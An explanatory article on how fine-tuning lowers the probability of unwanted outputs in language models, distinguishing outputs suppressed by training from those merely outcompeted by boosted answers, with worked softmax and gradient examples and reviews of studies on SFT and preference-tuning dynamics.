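# What fine-tuning suppresses and what it merely leaves unboosted in language models

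## What it means to suppress an output or merely not to favour it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually train one first to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or does some narrower job. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the outputs that developers want and, because probabilities have a fixed total, lowers the probability of others. Some of those become less likely only because the wanted outputs became more likely, while training lowers the probability of others directly. A user may be unable to tell the two cases apart, but they can differ a good deal in how easily the lost output returns.

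### Base models and the two kinds of tuning

A base model is a language model after the first stage of training, before any tuning for a task or an assistant role. It continues whatever text it is given. Lambert's textbook on the second stage, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The book also shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, fragments of a news chronology and a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

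Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The training objective is the same as in the first stage, except that the model learns to predict only the answers. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, uses those pairs to adjust the model without a separate model to score answers.

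So SFT supplies answers to copy, and preference tuning also supplies answers to avoid. But this difference in training data isn't enough to tell whether an output that became rarer was a target or merely lost probability to other outputs. For example, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that long runs of DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely.

### Why a fall in probability proves little

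Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

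p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

Here z(i) is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products become tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities. The log-probability is zero for an outcome that is certain and more negative for less likely outcomes.

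Because all tokens share a denominator, changing one token's logit changes every token's probability. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first logit rises to 3 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The second and third tokens each lose more than half their probability even though their own logits haven't changed. Both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, 0.467, so the second token is still e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the third.

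Ren and Sutherland make the same point about complete answers. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so training that raises one answer pushes down on the rest. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose among integers, has an extreme case. When offered thirty integers, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability, while the instruction-tuned version gave it 0.9996. The total probability of the other twenty-nine numbers fell from about 0.97 to 0.0004, an average fall of more than two-thousandfold. This can be explained without supposing that the training contained anything against those numbers.

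In another pair of models from the same study, the base model gave 17 the highest probability, 0.178. The tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993, and 17 almost disappeared. This need not mean that tuning suppressed 17 in particular. If the probability of every number other than 15 had shrunk by the same factor, 17 would have ended up near 0.0013 and would probably never have appeared in a modest sample.

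### The proportional fall

A fall therefore needs a yardstick, and the natural one is the fall that competition alone would produce. Call the outputs that tuning made more likely the favoured outputs. Let f₀ be their total probability before tuning and f₁ their total afterwards. If everything else shrank by a common factor, that factor would be

k = (1 − f₁) / (1 − f₀)

The proportional fall is the drop from an output's old probability p₀ to k × p₀. From here on, an output is boosted if tuning made it more likely. It is outcompeted, or left unboosted, if tuning made it less likely by no more than the proportional fall. It is suppressed if tuning made it less likely by more than that. The same definitions apply to an output class, which is a set of possible outputs of one kind, such as refusals or raw web text.

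Suppose a base model receives a request that could lead to harm. It gives probability 0.20 to a helpful assistant-style answer, 0.50 to a list of further questions, 0.25 to a refusal and 0.05 to a harmful answer. Tuning raises the assistant-style answer to 0.90. The combined probability of the other three classes falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so k is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125.

| Output class | Base model | After a purely proportional fall | Change in log-probability |
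|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answer | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| Further questions | 0.50 | 0.0625 | −2.08 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.03125 | −2.08 |
| Harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.00625 | −2.08 |

Even with no pressure on it, the harmful answer should fall to 0.00625, an eighth of its old value. If its measured probability were 0.005, competition would explain almost the whole drop. If it were 0.0001, the answer would be about 62 times rarer than competition explains and would count as suppressed. In that case, competition would account for 2.08 of the fall on a natural-log scale and suppression for a further 4.13.

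This is a working definition, and published usage is looser. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares several "suppression methods", including ordinary SFT on correct answers, which never shows the model the unwanted behaviour, and gradient-ascent unlearning, which trains directly against chosen text. In both cases the term describes the aim of the training, whether or not the probability of the unwanted output fell more than that of similar outputs.

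### Where the yardstick can mislead

The proportional fall is a baseline for comparison, not a forecast of what training will do, because the gradient of the training loss also moves the losing logits, which the three-token example left untouched. A related problem appears in older work on consumer choice, where several standard models imply that a new product draws its customers from existing products in proportion to their shares. Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, reviews the usual objection, that this rule ignores similarity, using the example of two laptops, one light and slow, the other heavy and fast. A newcomer identical to the light laptop should take all its buyers from that one and none from the heavy one.

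Similarity also matters in language models, but it can have the opposite effect. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one answer at first also raises the probabilities of similar answers, such as paraphrases, before competition lowers them. An answer that resembles the favoured one may therefore fall by less than its share, though it is still outcompeted by the definition above. This may apply to a harmful answer written in the same helpful tone as the training answers.

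If the only classes are "favoured" and "everything else", the second class always falls by exactly the proportional amount, because k is calculated from it. To detect suppression, a researcher has to compare how at least two unfavoured classes moved relative to each other. In the example, suppose refusals gained a little indirect support and settled at 0.09, still well below their old 0.25. If further questions and harmful answers shared the remaining 0.01 in their old ratio, the harmful answer would fall to about 0.0009, roughly a seventh of its proportional value. The formula would classify it as suppressed, though the only relative change among the unfavoured classes would be the gain in refusals.

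The calculation also has to be done prompt by prompt, because averaging over prompts can make an answer look suppressed when it has only shrunk in proportion to the other alternatives. Suppose the assistant answer has probability 0.50 on both a dangerous prompt and a safe one, while the harmful answer has 0.40 on the dangerous prompt and 0 on the safe one. Tuning raises the assistant answer to 0.95 on the dangerous prompt and changes nothing on the safe one. On the dangerous prompt, the total probability of all other answers falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the harmful answer falls in exact proportion, from 0.40 to 0.04. Averaged over both prompts, however, the harmful answer falls from 0.20 to 0.02, while a proportional fall would take it only to 0.11, so it appears suppressed more than fivefold.

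### Four separate questions

Accounts of what fine-tuning removes often treat four questions as one: whether the model produces the output less often when sampled, whether the output's probability fell by more than the proportional fall caused by boosting other outputs, whether the internal features behind it changed, and how much further training is needed to bring it back.

Sampling is the easiest and coarsest test. In the worked example, a hundred samples would contain no harmful answer about 53% of the time if its true probability were 0.00625, and 99% of the time if it were 0.0001, so finding none hardly distinguishes the two. A thousand samples would distinguish them much better, since at 0.00625 they would contain no harmful answer only about once in five hundred tries. Answering the second question requires the probabilities themselves, before and after tuning, for several classes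 of output. Researchers can compute those only with access to the model's scores, which is one reason so many comparisons have relied on samples.

The third question concerns the network's intermediate layers, where patterns of activity represent properties of the text such as its language or grammar. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural forgetting, in which a model stops producing an output, from representational forgetting, in which it loses the features that support the output. In the paper's experiments, behavioural forgetting came far sooner. Even without fine-tuning, a network can contain parts that act against an output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences in which one name appears twice and the correct continuation is a different name. In the fully trained models, certain attention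 heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) lower the logit of the repeated name. "Suppression" there means a mechanism inside one model, not a difference between a base model and a tuned one.

The fourth question can be answered by measuring how much further training a model needs to regain a lost output or ability. This measurement needs a reference point, because a model can learn almost anything given enough data. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppression applied during the first stage of training, uses a good one, a model whose training data had been filtered to leave out biomedical text. It counts the tokens of biomedical text each model needs before it predicts such text as well as an ordinary model does, then divides the treated model's count by the filtered model's. A ratio near one means that the treated model needs about as much text as the filtered one.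 A much lower ratio suggests that the treated model still had a good deal of the ability.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. The unchosen integers in gemma-3-4b almost disappeared from samples, and competition is enough to explain this. An output's probability could also fall by much more than its proportional share while the features behind it remain intact and a little training restores it.

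### The outputs at issue

Most of the research concerns four classes of output. Off-format text, such as web pages, lists of further questions and unfinished documents, is unlike the answers used in tuning. It makes up much of what a base model produces but is absent from most tuning data, so it is the most likely of the four to be merely outcompeted. Refusals are outputs that developers want to preserve when someone tunes a safety-trained model again for another purpose. Capabilities, such as writing in a second language, can seem to disappear after tuning on something narrow. Toxic and harmful completions are what safety training is meant to reduce.

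For that last class, the distinction affects what a developer can claim. If a tuned model gives no harmful answers in a test, that settles the sampling question for the prompts tested. Suppose a later prompt or round of tuning cancels the assistant answer's advantage and changes nothing else. In the worked example, a harmful answer that had only been outcompeted would return to a probability of 0.05, or one response in twenty. A harmful answer suppressed by the further factor of 62 would return to about 0.0008, or one in 1,200. Both models could have passed the same hundred-sample test before the change. Even the lower rate would not show what the network still represents internally, and Luo and colleagues caution that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not ensure that the representations supporting it are removed.

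## What the training loss does to outputs that are not in the data

Supervised fine-tuning also lowers the logits of tokens missing from the training answer, some much more than others, so their probabilities do not all fall by the same proportion.

### The push on each token

SFT minimises a loss called cross-entropy. At each position in a training answer, this is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, the target. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same loss as a comparison between the model's probabilities and a one-hot distribution, which gives the target 1 and every other token 0. In terms of logits, the loss at one position is

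L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log[exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where y is the target. The first term contains only the target's logit, but the second contains every logit in the vocabulary. Its derivative with respect to z(i) is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax formula for p(i). The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the one-hot target:

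∂L/∂z(i) = p(i) − 1 for the target, and p(i) for every other token

A gradient descent step of size η on the logits raises the target's logit by η × (1 − p(y)) and lowers every other logit by η × p(i). The decreases add up to the increase, and each is proportional to the token's current probability.

In this example, four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, the second token is the target, and we apply one step of size 1 directly to the logits.

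| Token | Before | Change in logit | After | After a purely proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.321 | 0.352 |
| Target | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Minor rival | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| Rare token | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.0059 |

The main rival loses 46% of its probability and the rare token only 3.5%. The main rival ends below its proportional value, so it counts as suppressed. The minor rival and the rare token end well above theirs, so they count as outcompeted. The step flattens the distribution over the alternatives. The main rival was 60 times as likely as the rare token before the step and is 33 times as likely after it. Four more steps of the same size would bring the target to 0.88 and the rare token to 0.0051, almost three times its value after a proportional fall.

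Real training takes much smaller steps, which can raise the rare token's probability even though its logit falls. With a step of 0.1, its probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The main rival loses 0.0269 of probability, the target gains only 0.0263, and the other two tokens gain the difference. Once the target is the most likely token, small steps lower the probability of every alternative.

At this level, training suppresses likely alternatives and barely affects rare ones. The size of the push depends on how much probability the model gave a token at that position, not on the token's content. Suppose a base model gives most of its probability to starting another question where the training data has an answer. The first token of that question gets the largest downward push, though nothing in the data singles it out, while a slur with a probability of one in a million at the same position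 gets almost none. This complicates the expectation that off-format text is merely outcompeted, because training can also suppress it directly.

*KLOD* (2026) raises a related concern about knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. Cross-entropy can fall because the target's logit rises or because the other logits drop. Both can raise the target's probability equally, but lowering the other logits can also change the alternatives' probabilities relative to each other, which an editor wants to leave alone. The loss also keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so training keeps boosting an answer that is already likely enough.

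### What shared parameters add

So far each logit has moved independently. In a real network all the logits depend on the same parameters, so a step on one prompt also changes the predictions for others. Ren and Sutherland break this influence into three factors. After one step on a training prompt x(u) with target y(u), the log-probabilities for another prompt x(o) change by approximately

Δ log π(x(o)) ≈ −η × A(x(o)) × K(x(o), x(u)) × G(x(u), y(u))

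where π is the list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The error is of order η², so the formula is good only for small steps.

G is the gap between prediction and target, the gradient derived above. It drives the update and shrinks as the target becomes more likely. K measures how similar the two inputs are for the network. It is the product of the two inputs' logit gradients with respect to the parameters. When K is large, a training step on one input strongly affects the output for the other.

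A keeps the probabilities summing to one by subtracting the average change across the vocabulary, weighted by current probabilities, from each logit's change. This is why a small step raises the rare token's probability in the four-token example even though its logit falls. The logit falls by only 0.01 per unit of step size, while the weighted average change is −0.158 per unit, mostly because of the main rival.

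Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to answer "4" for other images of 4s and, to a lesser degree, for images of 9s, which look similar. In Ren (2025), *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that extends this work, the same step has almost no effect on images of 0s. To add up these effects over a training run, Ren assumes that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable. In the digit network, the ranking became fairly stable after about 30 passes through the data.

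In language models, K raises the probability of answers similar to the training answer, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything else. Similar answers become more likely early in training and less likely later. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the shrinking gap between the model's predictions and the training answer, which weakens the upward effect until the downward effect outweighs it.

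That explanation is incomplete, because both pressures are proportional to G and a smaller gap would weaken them by the same factor. The balance between them changes because of the weighted average in A. Suppose a step raises the target's logit by 0.10 and a similar token's by 0.05, leaves the other logits unchanged, and the similar token has a probability of 0.1. If the target's probability is also 0.1, the average rise is 0.015, and the similar token gains about 0.035 in log-probability. If the target's probability is already 0.8, the average rise is 0.085, which is more than the similar token's 0.05, so the similar token loses about 0.035.

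Training never pushes up an output that has nothing in common with the training answer. If K were zero for every unfavoured output, their probabilities would all fall by the same proportion. SFT suppresses an output only if it lowers the output's logits relative to those of other alternatives, either because the output was a likely alternative at a training position or because it resembles one that was.

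### From tokens to whole answers

The worked example is about rare tokens, and for several reasons it doesn't apply to rare complete answers.

An answer can be rare even though all its tokens are likely. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000. If one of those tokens competes with the target at a training position, the loss pushes its probability down strongly because it is likely there. Small changes also compound. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 1% less likely, the whole answer becomes 87% less likely.

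Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible answers of length L. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the training answer, never from its own output (teacher forcing), so the loss acts directly only on predictions along the training answer. If another answer differs from the training answer at the first token, the loss acts directly on that token but not on the ones after it. The probabilities of the remaining tokens change only through shared parameters. If a user supplies that first token, the rest of the answer might be about as likely as it was before fine-tuning.

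Answers can also share tokens. If a helpful reply and a harmful one both start with "Sure", training on the helpful reply makes the opening of the harmful one more likely. Ren and Sutherland's formula for whole answers accounts for this by adding up the influence of every token in the training answer on each token of the other answer, and K depends on both answers as well as both prompts. There are too many possible answers to track them all, so they track a selection of types, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

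### Whether cross-entropy penalises other answers

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), a well-known paper on preference tuning, seems to contradict the gradient derived above. It argues that cross-entropy alone does not directly penalize the logits of tokens outside the training answer, because the loss multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if it is the target and by 0 if it isn't, so the other tokens drop out of the sum.

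Non-target tokens drop out of the cross-entropy sum, but they still affect the loss because they remain in the denominator of the target's probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to a non-target token's logit is that token's probability, p(i), which is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the logit at every step.

The argument does hold for rejected answers, which are Hong and colleagues' concern. The loss has no term for answers that people disliked. In the worked example, the main rival would receive the same downward push whether it was a harmless synonym of the target or the start of an insult. A rejected answer usually resembles the chosen one, since it replies to the same prompt in the same conversational style, so the upward pull through K can outweigh the downward push. When Hong and colleagues tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen answers only, the log-probability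 of the rejected answers rose as well. They conclude that training needs a separate term to penalize rejected answers.

Cross-entropy pushes down tokens other than the target, regardless of which ones a developer wants to remove. A developer who tunes a model on polite answers therefore can't assume that rude ones have become less likely, let alone that training has suppressed them.

### Keeping the alternatives in proportion

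Several recent papers change the loss. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect the alternatives to which a base model gave substantial probability. It reports many positions where a model divides its probability almost evenly among a few tokens. In the middle of one algebra solution, for example, "divide", "let" and "we" each had a third of the probability. The training answer contains only one of these tokens, and cross-entropy pushes the other two down hardest because they are the most probable alternatives.

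LP-SFT takes the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position and removes the target if present. It then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to one, in both the base model and the model being trained, and adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The penalty is zero when the probabilities of all these alternatives have fallen by the same factor, however large, so LP-SFT in effect trains the model to keep any fall proportional.

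Both the removal and the rescaling are necessary. Suppose three tokens each start with a probability of one third, and the penalty has the same weight as the cross-entropy. If the target stayed in the protected set, the two terms would balance at a target probability of 0.67. If the target were removed without the rescaling, they would balance at 0.60. With both, the target probability can still rise to 1.

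Wang and colleagues measured what share of the alternatives with a probability of at least 0.05 in the base model fell below 0.001 after tuning on general instructions. The share was 3.7% to 13.3% with cross-entropy, depending on the model, and 0.8% to 1.8% with LP-SFT. By this measure, most plausible alternatives survived tuning even with cross-entropy. However, the measure doesn't separate suppression from competition. If the target's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and all the alternatives shrink in proportion, one that started at 0.05 ends at 0.0001.

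The effect on ability was larger. After tuning on a mixture of maths, code and general instructions, Qwen3-14B solved 51.6% of the problems in a maths test on a single attempt with cross-entropy and 64.2% with LP-SFT. The base model solved 69.5%. This fits the idea that SFT does damage by disrupting the alternatives, but LP-SFT didn't always help. When the team tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths, it scored 31.7% on the same test with cross-entropy and 25.4% with LP-SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model has alternatives more worth preserving.

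### Changing the strength of the push

Other losses leave the alternatives in the same relation to each other and change how hard training pushes overall. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study losses that depend only on the target's probability p. One family of them is

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

which becomes ordinary cross-entropy as α approaches zero and 1 − p when α is 1. For every loss in this family, the changes to the logits are those of cross-entropy multiplied by p^α. The target still goes up, the others still go down, and each alternative's part of the fall is still proportional to its own probability.

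With α = 1, all the changes in the worked example are 30% as large as under cross-entropy, because the target starts at 0.30. The main rival then falls to 0.517 instead of 0.321. If the target had started at 0.01, the changes would have been a hundredth as large, and the model would have learned almost nothing from that token.

Whether training with 1 − p instead of cross-entropy helps depends on how probable the training answers already are under the base model. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of its maths training answers an average probability of 0.81 before tuning. Its average score over five maths tests was 22.7 after training with cross-entropy and 36.5 with 1 − p. In medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. On puzzles involving words drawn in text characters, where it was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B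 got 35.2% exactly right with cross-entropy and none with 1 − p. When the right answer is unlikely at first, training has to push down the outputs the model favours at full strength, as cross-entropy does.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) arrives at nearly the same loss by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from rewards. The paper shows that the SFT gradient equals a reinforcement-learning gradient in which only an exact copy of the training answer earns a reward, and that reward is divided by the answer's probability. An unlikely training answer therefore gets a very large weight. To correct this, the paper proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss at each token by the token's current probability and so gives the same gradient as the loss 1 − p.

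Wu and colleagues blame this inverse weighting for excessively large gradients and unstable training. The gradient on the logits suggests a milder effect, because the push on the target's logit is η × (1 − p), which never exceeds η however unlikely the target is. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the model would produce the answer by itself, which allows SFT to teach unlikely answers. DFT gives up some of this ability. On a set of factual questions, SFT raised a model's accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT did better on maths, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 before tuning, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT.

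DFT also made the model's probabilities more extreme. SFT mostly raised the probability of the least likely tokens in the training answers, whereas DFT made some tokens in those answers more likely and others less likely, often commas and words such as "the" and "let". Wang and colleagues found that DFT pushed the probability of about 70% of plausible alternatives below 0.001, far more than cross-entropy did.

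This seems strange because the 1 − p loss pushes the model more gently than cross-entropy at every step. A likely reason is that the two losses have different minima when averaged over many examples. Suppose the training data continue the same context with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average 1 − p loss is 1 − 0.6 × p(A) − 0.4 × p(B), which is lowest when A has all the probability. B would disappear from the model's output even though 40% of the examples contain it and none marks it as wrong.

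## Tracking the probability of different answers during supervised tuning

When an answer resembles the training answer, SFT raises its probability because the two are similar and lowers it because they compete for probability. Ren and Sutherland couldn't tell from the equations which effect is larger in a real model, so they measured it. They chose a fixed list of answers and repeatedly recorded the probability of each as a model trained. Their models were small even for 2024, but the method works on any model whose probabilities a researcher can read.

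### Fourteen answers to each prompt

The training data came from two public collections of answer pairs. In Anthropic-HH, people compared two replies in a conversation and picked the better one. In UltraFeedback, a language model rated answers to a wide range of instructions. Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 examples at random from each and tuned models on only the prompts and the chosen answers. They used four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion.

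They then picked 500 of the training prompts and attached fourteen answers to each. Every 25 updates (100 training examples), they computed the log-probability of each complete answer and averaged the results for each type of answer over the 500 prompts. One pass through the data gave 50 readings.

Nine of the fourteen tracked answers were plausible replies to the prompt: the chosen answer, the rejected answer, the model's own answer before tuning, and three rewordings each of the chosen and rejected answers. For each, the model wrote one rewording and GPT-4 wrote two, one that kept the meaning but changed the words and one that kept the form but changed the meaning. The other five answers didn't fit the prompt: the chosen answer to a different training question, the chosen answer to a question from the test data, an unrelated English sentence, the chosen answer with its words shuffled, and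 an unrelated sentence with its words shuffled. For a conversation about cigarette smell in a room, the unrelated sentence described a purple cat dancing at night.

### Which answers rose and which fell

| Type of answer | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer, the training target | Rose throughout |
| Chosen answer to another training question | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
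| Rejected answer | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Rewordings of the chosen and rejected answers | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Chosen answer to a test question | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell, with an earlier turning point |
| Shuffled words | Fell from the start |
| The model's own answer before tuning | Fell |

The curves had similar shapes across models and datasets. In one run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose from −130 to −90 over eight passes through the data, which multiplies the probability of a typical answer by about 2 × 10¹⁷. The early gains of the other answers were small by comparison, but even a gain of 2 units makes an answer more than seven times as likely.

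The turning points fit the explanation that the balance between similarity and competition changes during training. The probability of answers to test questions kept rising for longer than that of the unrelated sentences. These answers are also more like the training answers, since both are replies to someone, whereas the unrelated sentences are mostly descriptions.

Swapping the training target gives stronger evidence. After ordinary training, rewordings of the chosen answer fell in probability more slowly than the model's own earlier answer, while rewordings of the rejected answer fell about as fast as that earlier answer. Training Pythia-1.4B on the rejected answers instead reversed the pattern. Both runs used the same prompts and scored the same answers, so the difference must come from which answer the model was learning.

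The team also scored answers to test prompts, where neither the prompt nor the answers had appeared in training. Judging the curves by eye, they found that the difference between training and test prompts was largest for the chosen answers, smaller for answers to other training questions, and smallest for rewordings. Training thus raised an answer's score less when the answer was further from those the model was trained on.

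Rewordings that kept the form of an answer usually had higher probabilities than those that kept its meaning. Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that SFT may teach form more than meaning. This observation is less secure than the earlier ones because the log-probability of a complete answer is a sum over its tokens, so short answers tend to score higher. In the cigarette example, the rewording that kept the form has ten words and the one that kept the meaning has sixteen.

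### Answers borrowed from other questions

Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, even though no training example paired them with the prompt being tested. Ren and Sutherland explain that such an answer becomes more probable both because it resembles the right answer and because the model trains on that same text under its own prompt. The second effect continues as long as training does, so competition never outweighs it. By the definition based on the proportional fall, these answers are boosted, although nobody wanted them as replies to these prompts.

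The team links this to a kind of hallucination in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. In his thesis, Ren calls the explanation hypothetical and gives an example. A user asks for code that computes a statistic called the F1 score with a particular software library, and the model calls a function named "fscore". The library has no such function, but people use the name in casual discussions.

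The example fits the experiment only loosely, because the model would have learned that name in its first stage of training, while the curves track answers it saw during tuning. Complete answers to other questions also remained extremely unlikely even after their probability rose. The model can produce this kind of hallucination by borrowing only a phrase, and an average over complete answers can't show whether a particular phrase became likely enough to appear.

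### Why rejected answers rose in one study and later fell in the other

Hong and colleagues ran their pilot on the same conversation data, also called HH-RLHF. They trained OPT-350M only on the chosen answers, but the log-probabilities of the rejected answers still rose and were sometimes higher than those of the chosen ones. They showed no later fall like the one Ren and Sutherland recorded.

One likely reason is the length of training. Hong and colleagues' standard SFT setting is a single pass through the data, and a short run can end before the fall begins. The number of passes is only a rough guide, though, because the two teams also used different learning rates. Hong and colleagues used a maximum of 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate that Ren and Sutherland give for a set of runs combining SFT with preference tuning.

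The choice of prompts may matter even more. Hong and colleagues scored the answers in each batch as training reached it. In a single pass every batch is new, so the model hasn't yet learned the chosen answer that would compete with the rejected one. Both answers can become more likely because the model is learning the style of the conversations. Ren and Sutherland instead scored answers to the same 500 training prompts over several passes. As the model memorised the chosen answers, the rejected ones became less likely.

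The scores also differ, because Hong and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, while Ren and Sutherland summed it. For a single answer, the two scores always move in the same direction, but their averages over many answers may not. Suppose the log-probability of a 10-token answer rises by 0.5 per token and that of a 200-token answer falls by 0.1 per token. Averaged over the two answers, the per-token score rises by 0.2, while the summed score falls by 7.5.

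Model size is a weaker explanation, since the smallest Pythia model is close in size to OPT-350M and its curves resembled those of the larger Pythia models. Neither team tested these explanations against each other, but the results are compatible if the pilot covered the early part of tuning, when learning the general style outweighs learning particular answers.

Early SFT can raise the probability of any unwanted answer that shares the topic, language and tone of the wanted one. Ren offers this early boost to a wide range of similar answers, good or bad, as part of the reason SFT alone may not align a model with what people want. However, Ren and Sutherland describe both the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets as reasonably good, so the curves don't show how much SFT would boost a dangerous reply written in the same helpful style.

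### Evidence from larger models

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise in Llama-2-70B-Chat, a much larger model that had already been tuned as an assistant. They had the model write 30 solutions to each of several thousand school maths problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct. When they tuned the model on correct solutions only, the wrong ones also became more likely and stayed close to the correct ones in log-probability. Tuning on solutions written by people left a slightly bigger gap, but it hardly raised the log-probability of the model's own correct solutions.

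Wrong solutions restate the same problem as correct ones, use the same notation and may contain many correct steps before the mistake. Training on correct solutions therefore also makes much of a wrong solution more likely.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, come closer to Ren and Sutherland's design because they follow several types of answer through training. They tuned Mistral-7B for one pass on the correct answers to up to 6,615 school science questions, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original network unchanged. On test questions, they tracked the correct answer, the most likely wrong option, an answer taken from another science question, and text from an unrelated test.

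The correct answers became more likely, while unrelated text and answers from other science questions became less likely. The plausible wrong options barely fell. Accuracy improved only from 60.0% to 66.3%, which is consistent with the model learning what kind of answer to give more than how to reject plausible wrong ones. Unlike the rejected answers in the other studies, the wrong options did not clearly become more likely. Answers in this test are only a few words long, so the wrong options may share too little text with the correct one for training to make them more likely too.

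Hamdan and Yuret trained a second copy by ordinary SFT on wrong answers. On the test questions, wrong options became much more likely, answers from other science questions rose less, and correct answers fell. The correct and wrong options have the same topic and form, and this copy never trained on a correct answer, so the way the model represents similarity between answers must include something related to correctness. Wording alone is therefore not enough to judge similarity, because an unwanted answer can read like the training answer and still differ in a way that affects how its probability changes.

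### Whether the falling answers were suppressed

An answer whose probability rises and then falls during tuning may still end up more likely than it started. If its log-probability goes from −100 to −95 and then to −98, tuning has boosted it overall. If it keeps falling to −103, it has become less likely, and only then does it make sense to ask whether the fall was more than proportional. Whether an answer counts as boosted can therefore depend on the number of training steps.

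Calculating the proportional fall requires f₀ and f₁, the total probabilities of all the favoured outputs before and after tuning. The curves don't show these totals. A chosen answer with a log-probability of −90 has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹, even after its large gain. If it were the only favoured output, k would be almost exactly 1, and nearly any fall elsewhere would count as suppression. But an enormous number of unscored answers must also have risen, and their total probability could be large.

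The curves do allow a relative comparison. If the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt both fall to the same fraction k of their starting values, both log-probabilities change by log k, and subtracting one change from the other removes the unknown k. This also works for averages over prompts, because each change in log-probability is measured within a single prompt. Averaging log-probabilities thus avoids the false suppression that can result from averaging probabilities.

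By this test, the probabilities of the unfavoured answers did not all fall in proportion. Shuffled words became less likely from the start, while ordinary sentences at first became more likely. Rewordings of the chosen answer held up better than the model's own earlier answer. The comparison can't show which of the two answers departed from the proportional fall, since one may look suppressed only because the other was boosted.

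A very large fall would be more informative, because the factor k can't be smaller than 1 − f₁, the probability left for all unfavoured outputs after tuning. If an answer's log-probability fell by 10, its probability would shrink by a factor of about 22,000. Competition between complete answers could explain this only if all the unfavoured outputs together ended with less than about one part in 22,000 of the probability.

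Even then, the verdict would depend on whether the calculation is done for whole answers or for individual tokens. Suppose the total probability of the favoured tokens at each position rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and every other token falls in exact proportion, to 0.8 of its old probability. A 50-token answer made entirely of unfavoured tokens then becomes about 70,000 times less likely. This is a much larger fall than the answer would have if probability were redistributed proportionally among whole answers, even though each of its tokens fell only in proportion.

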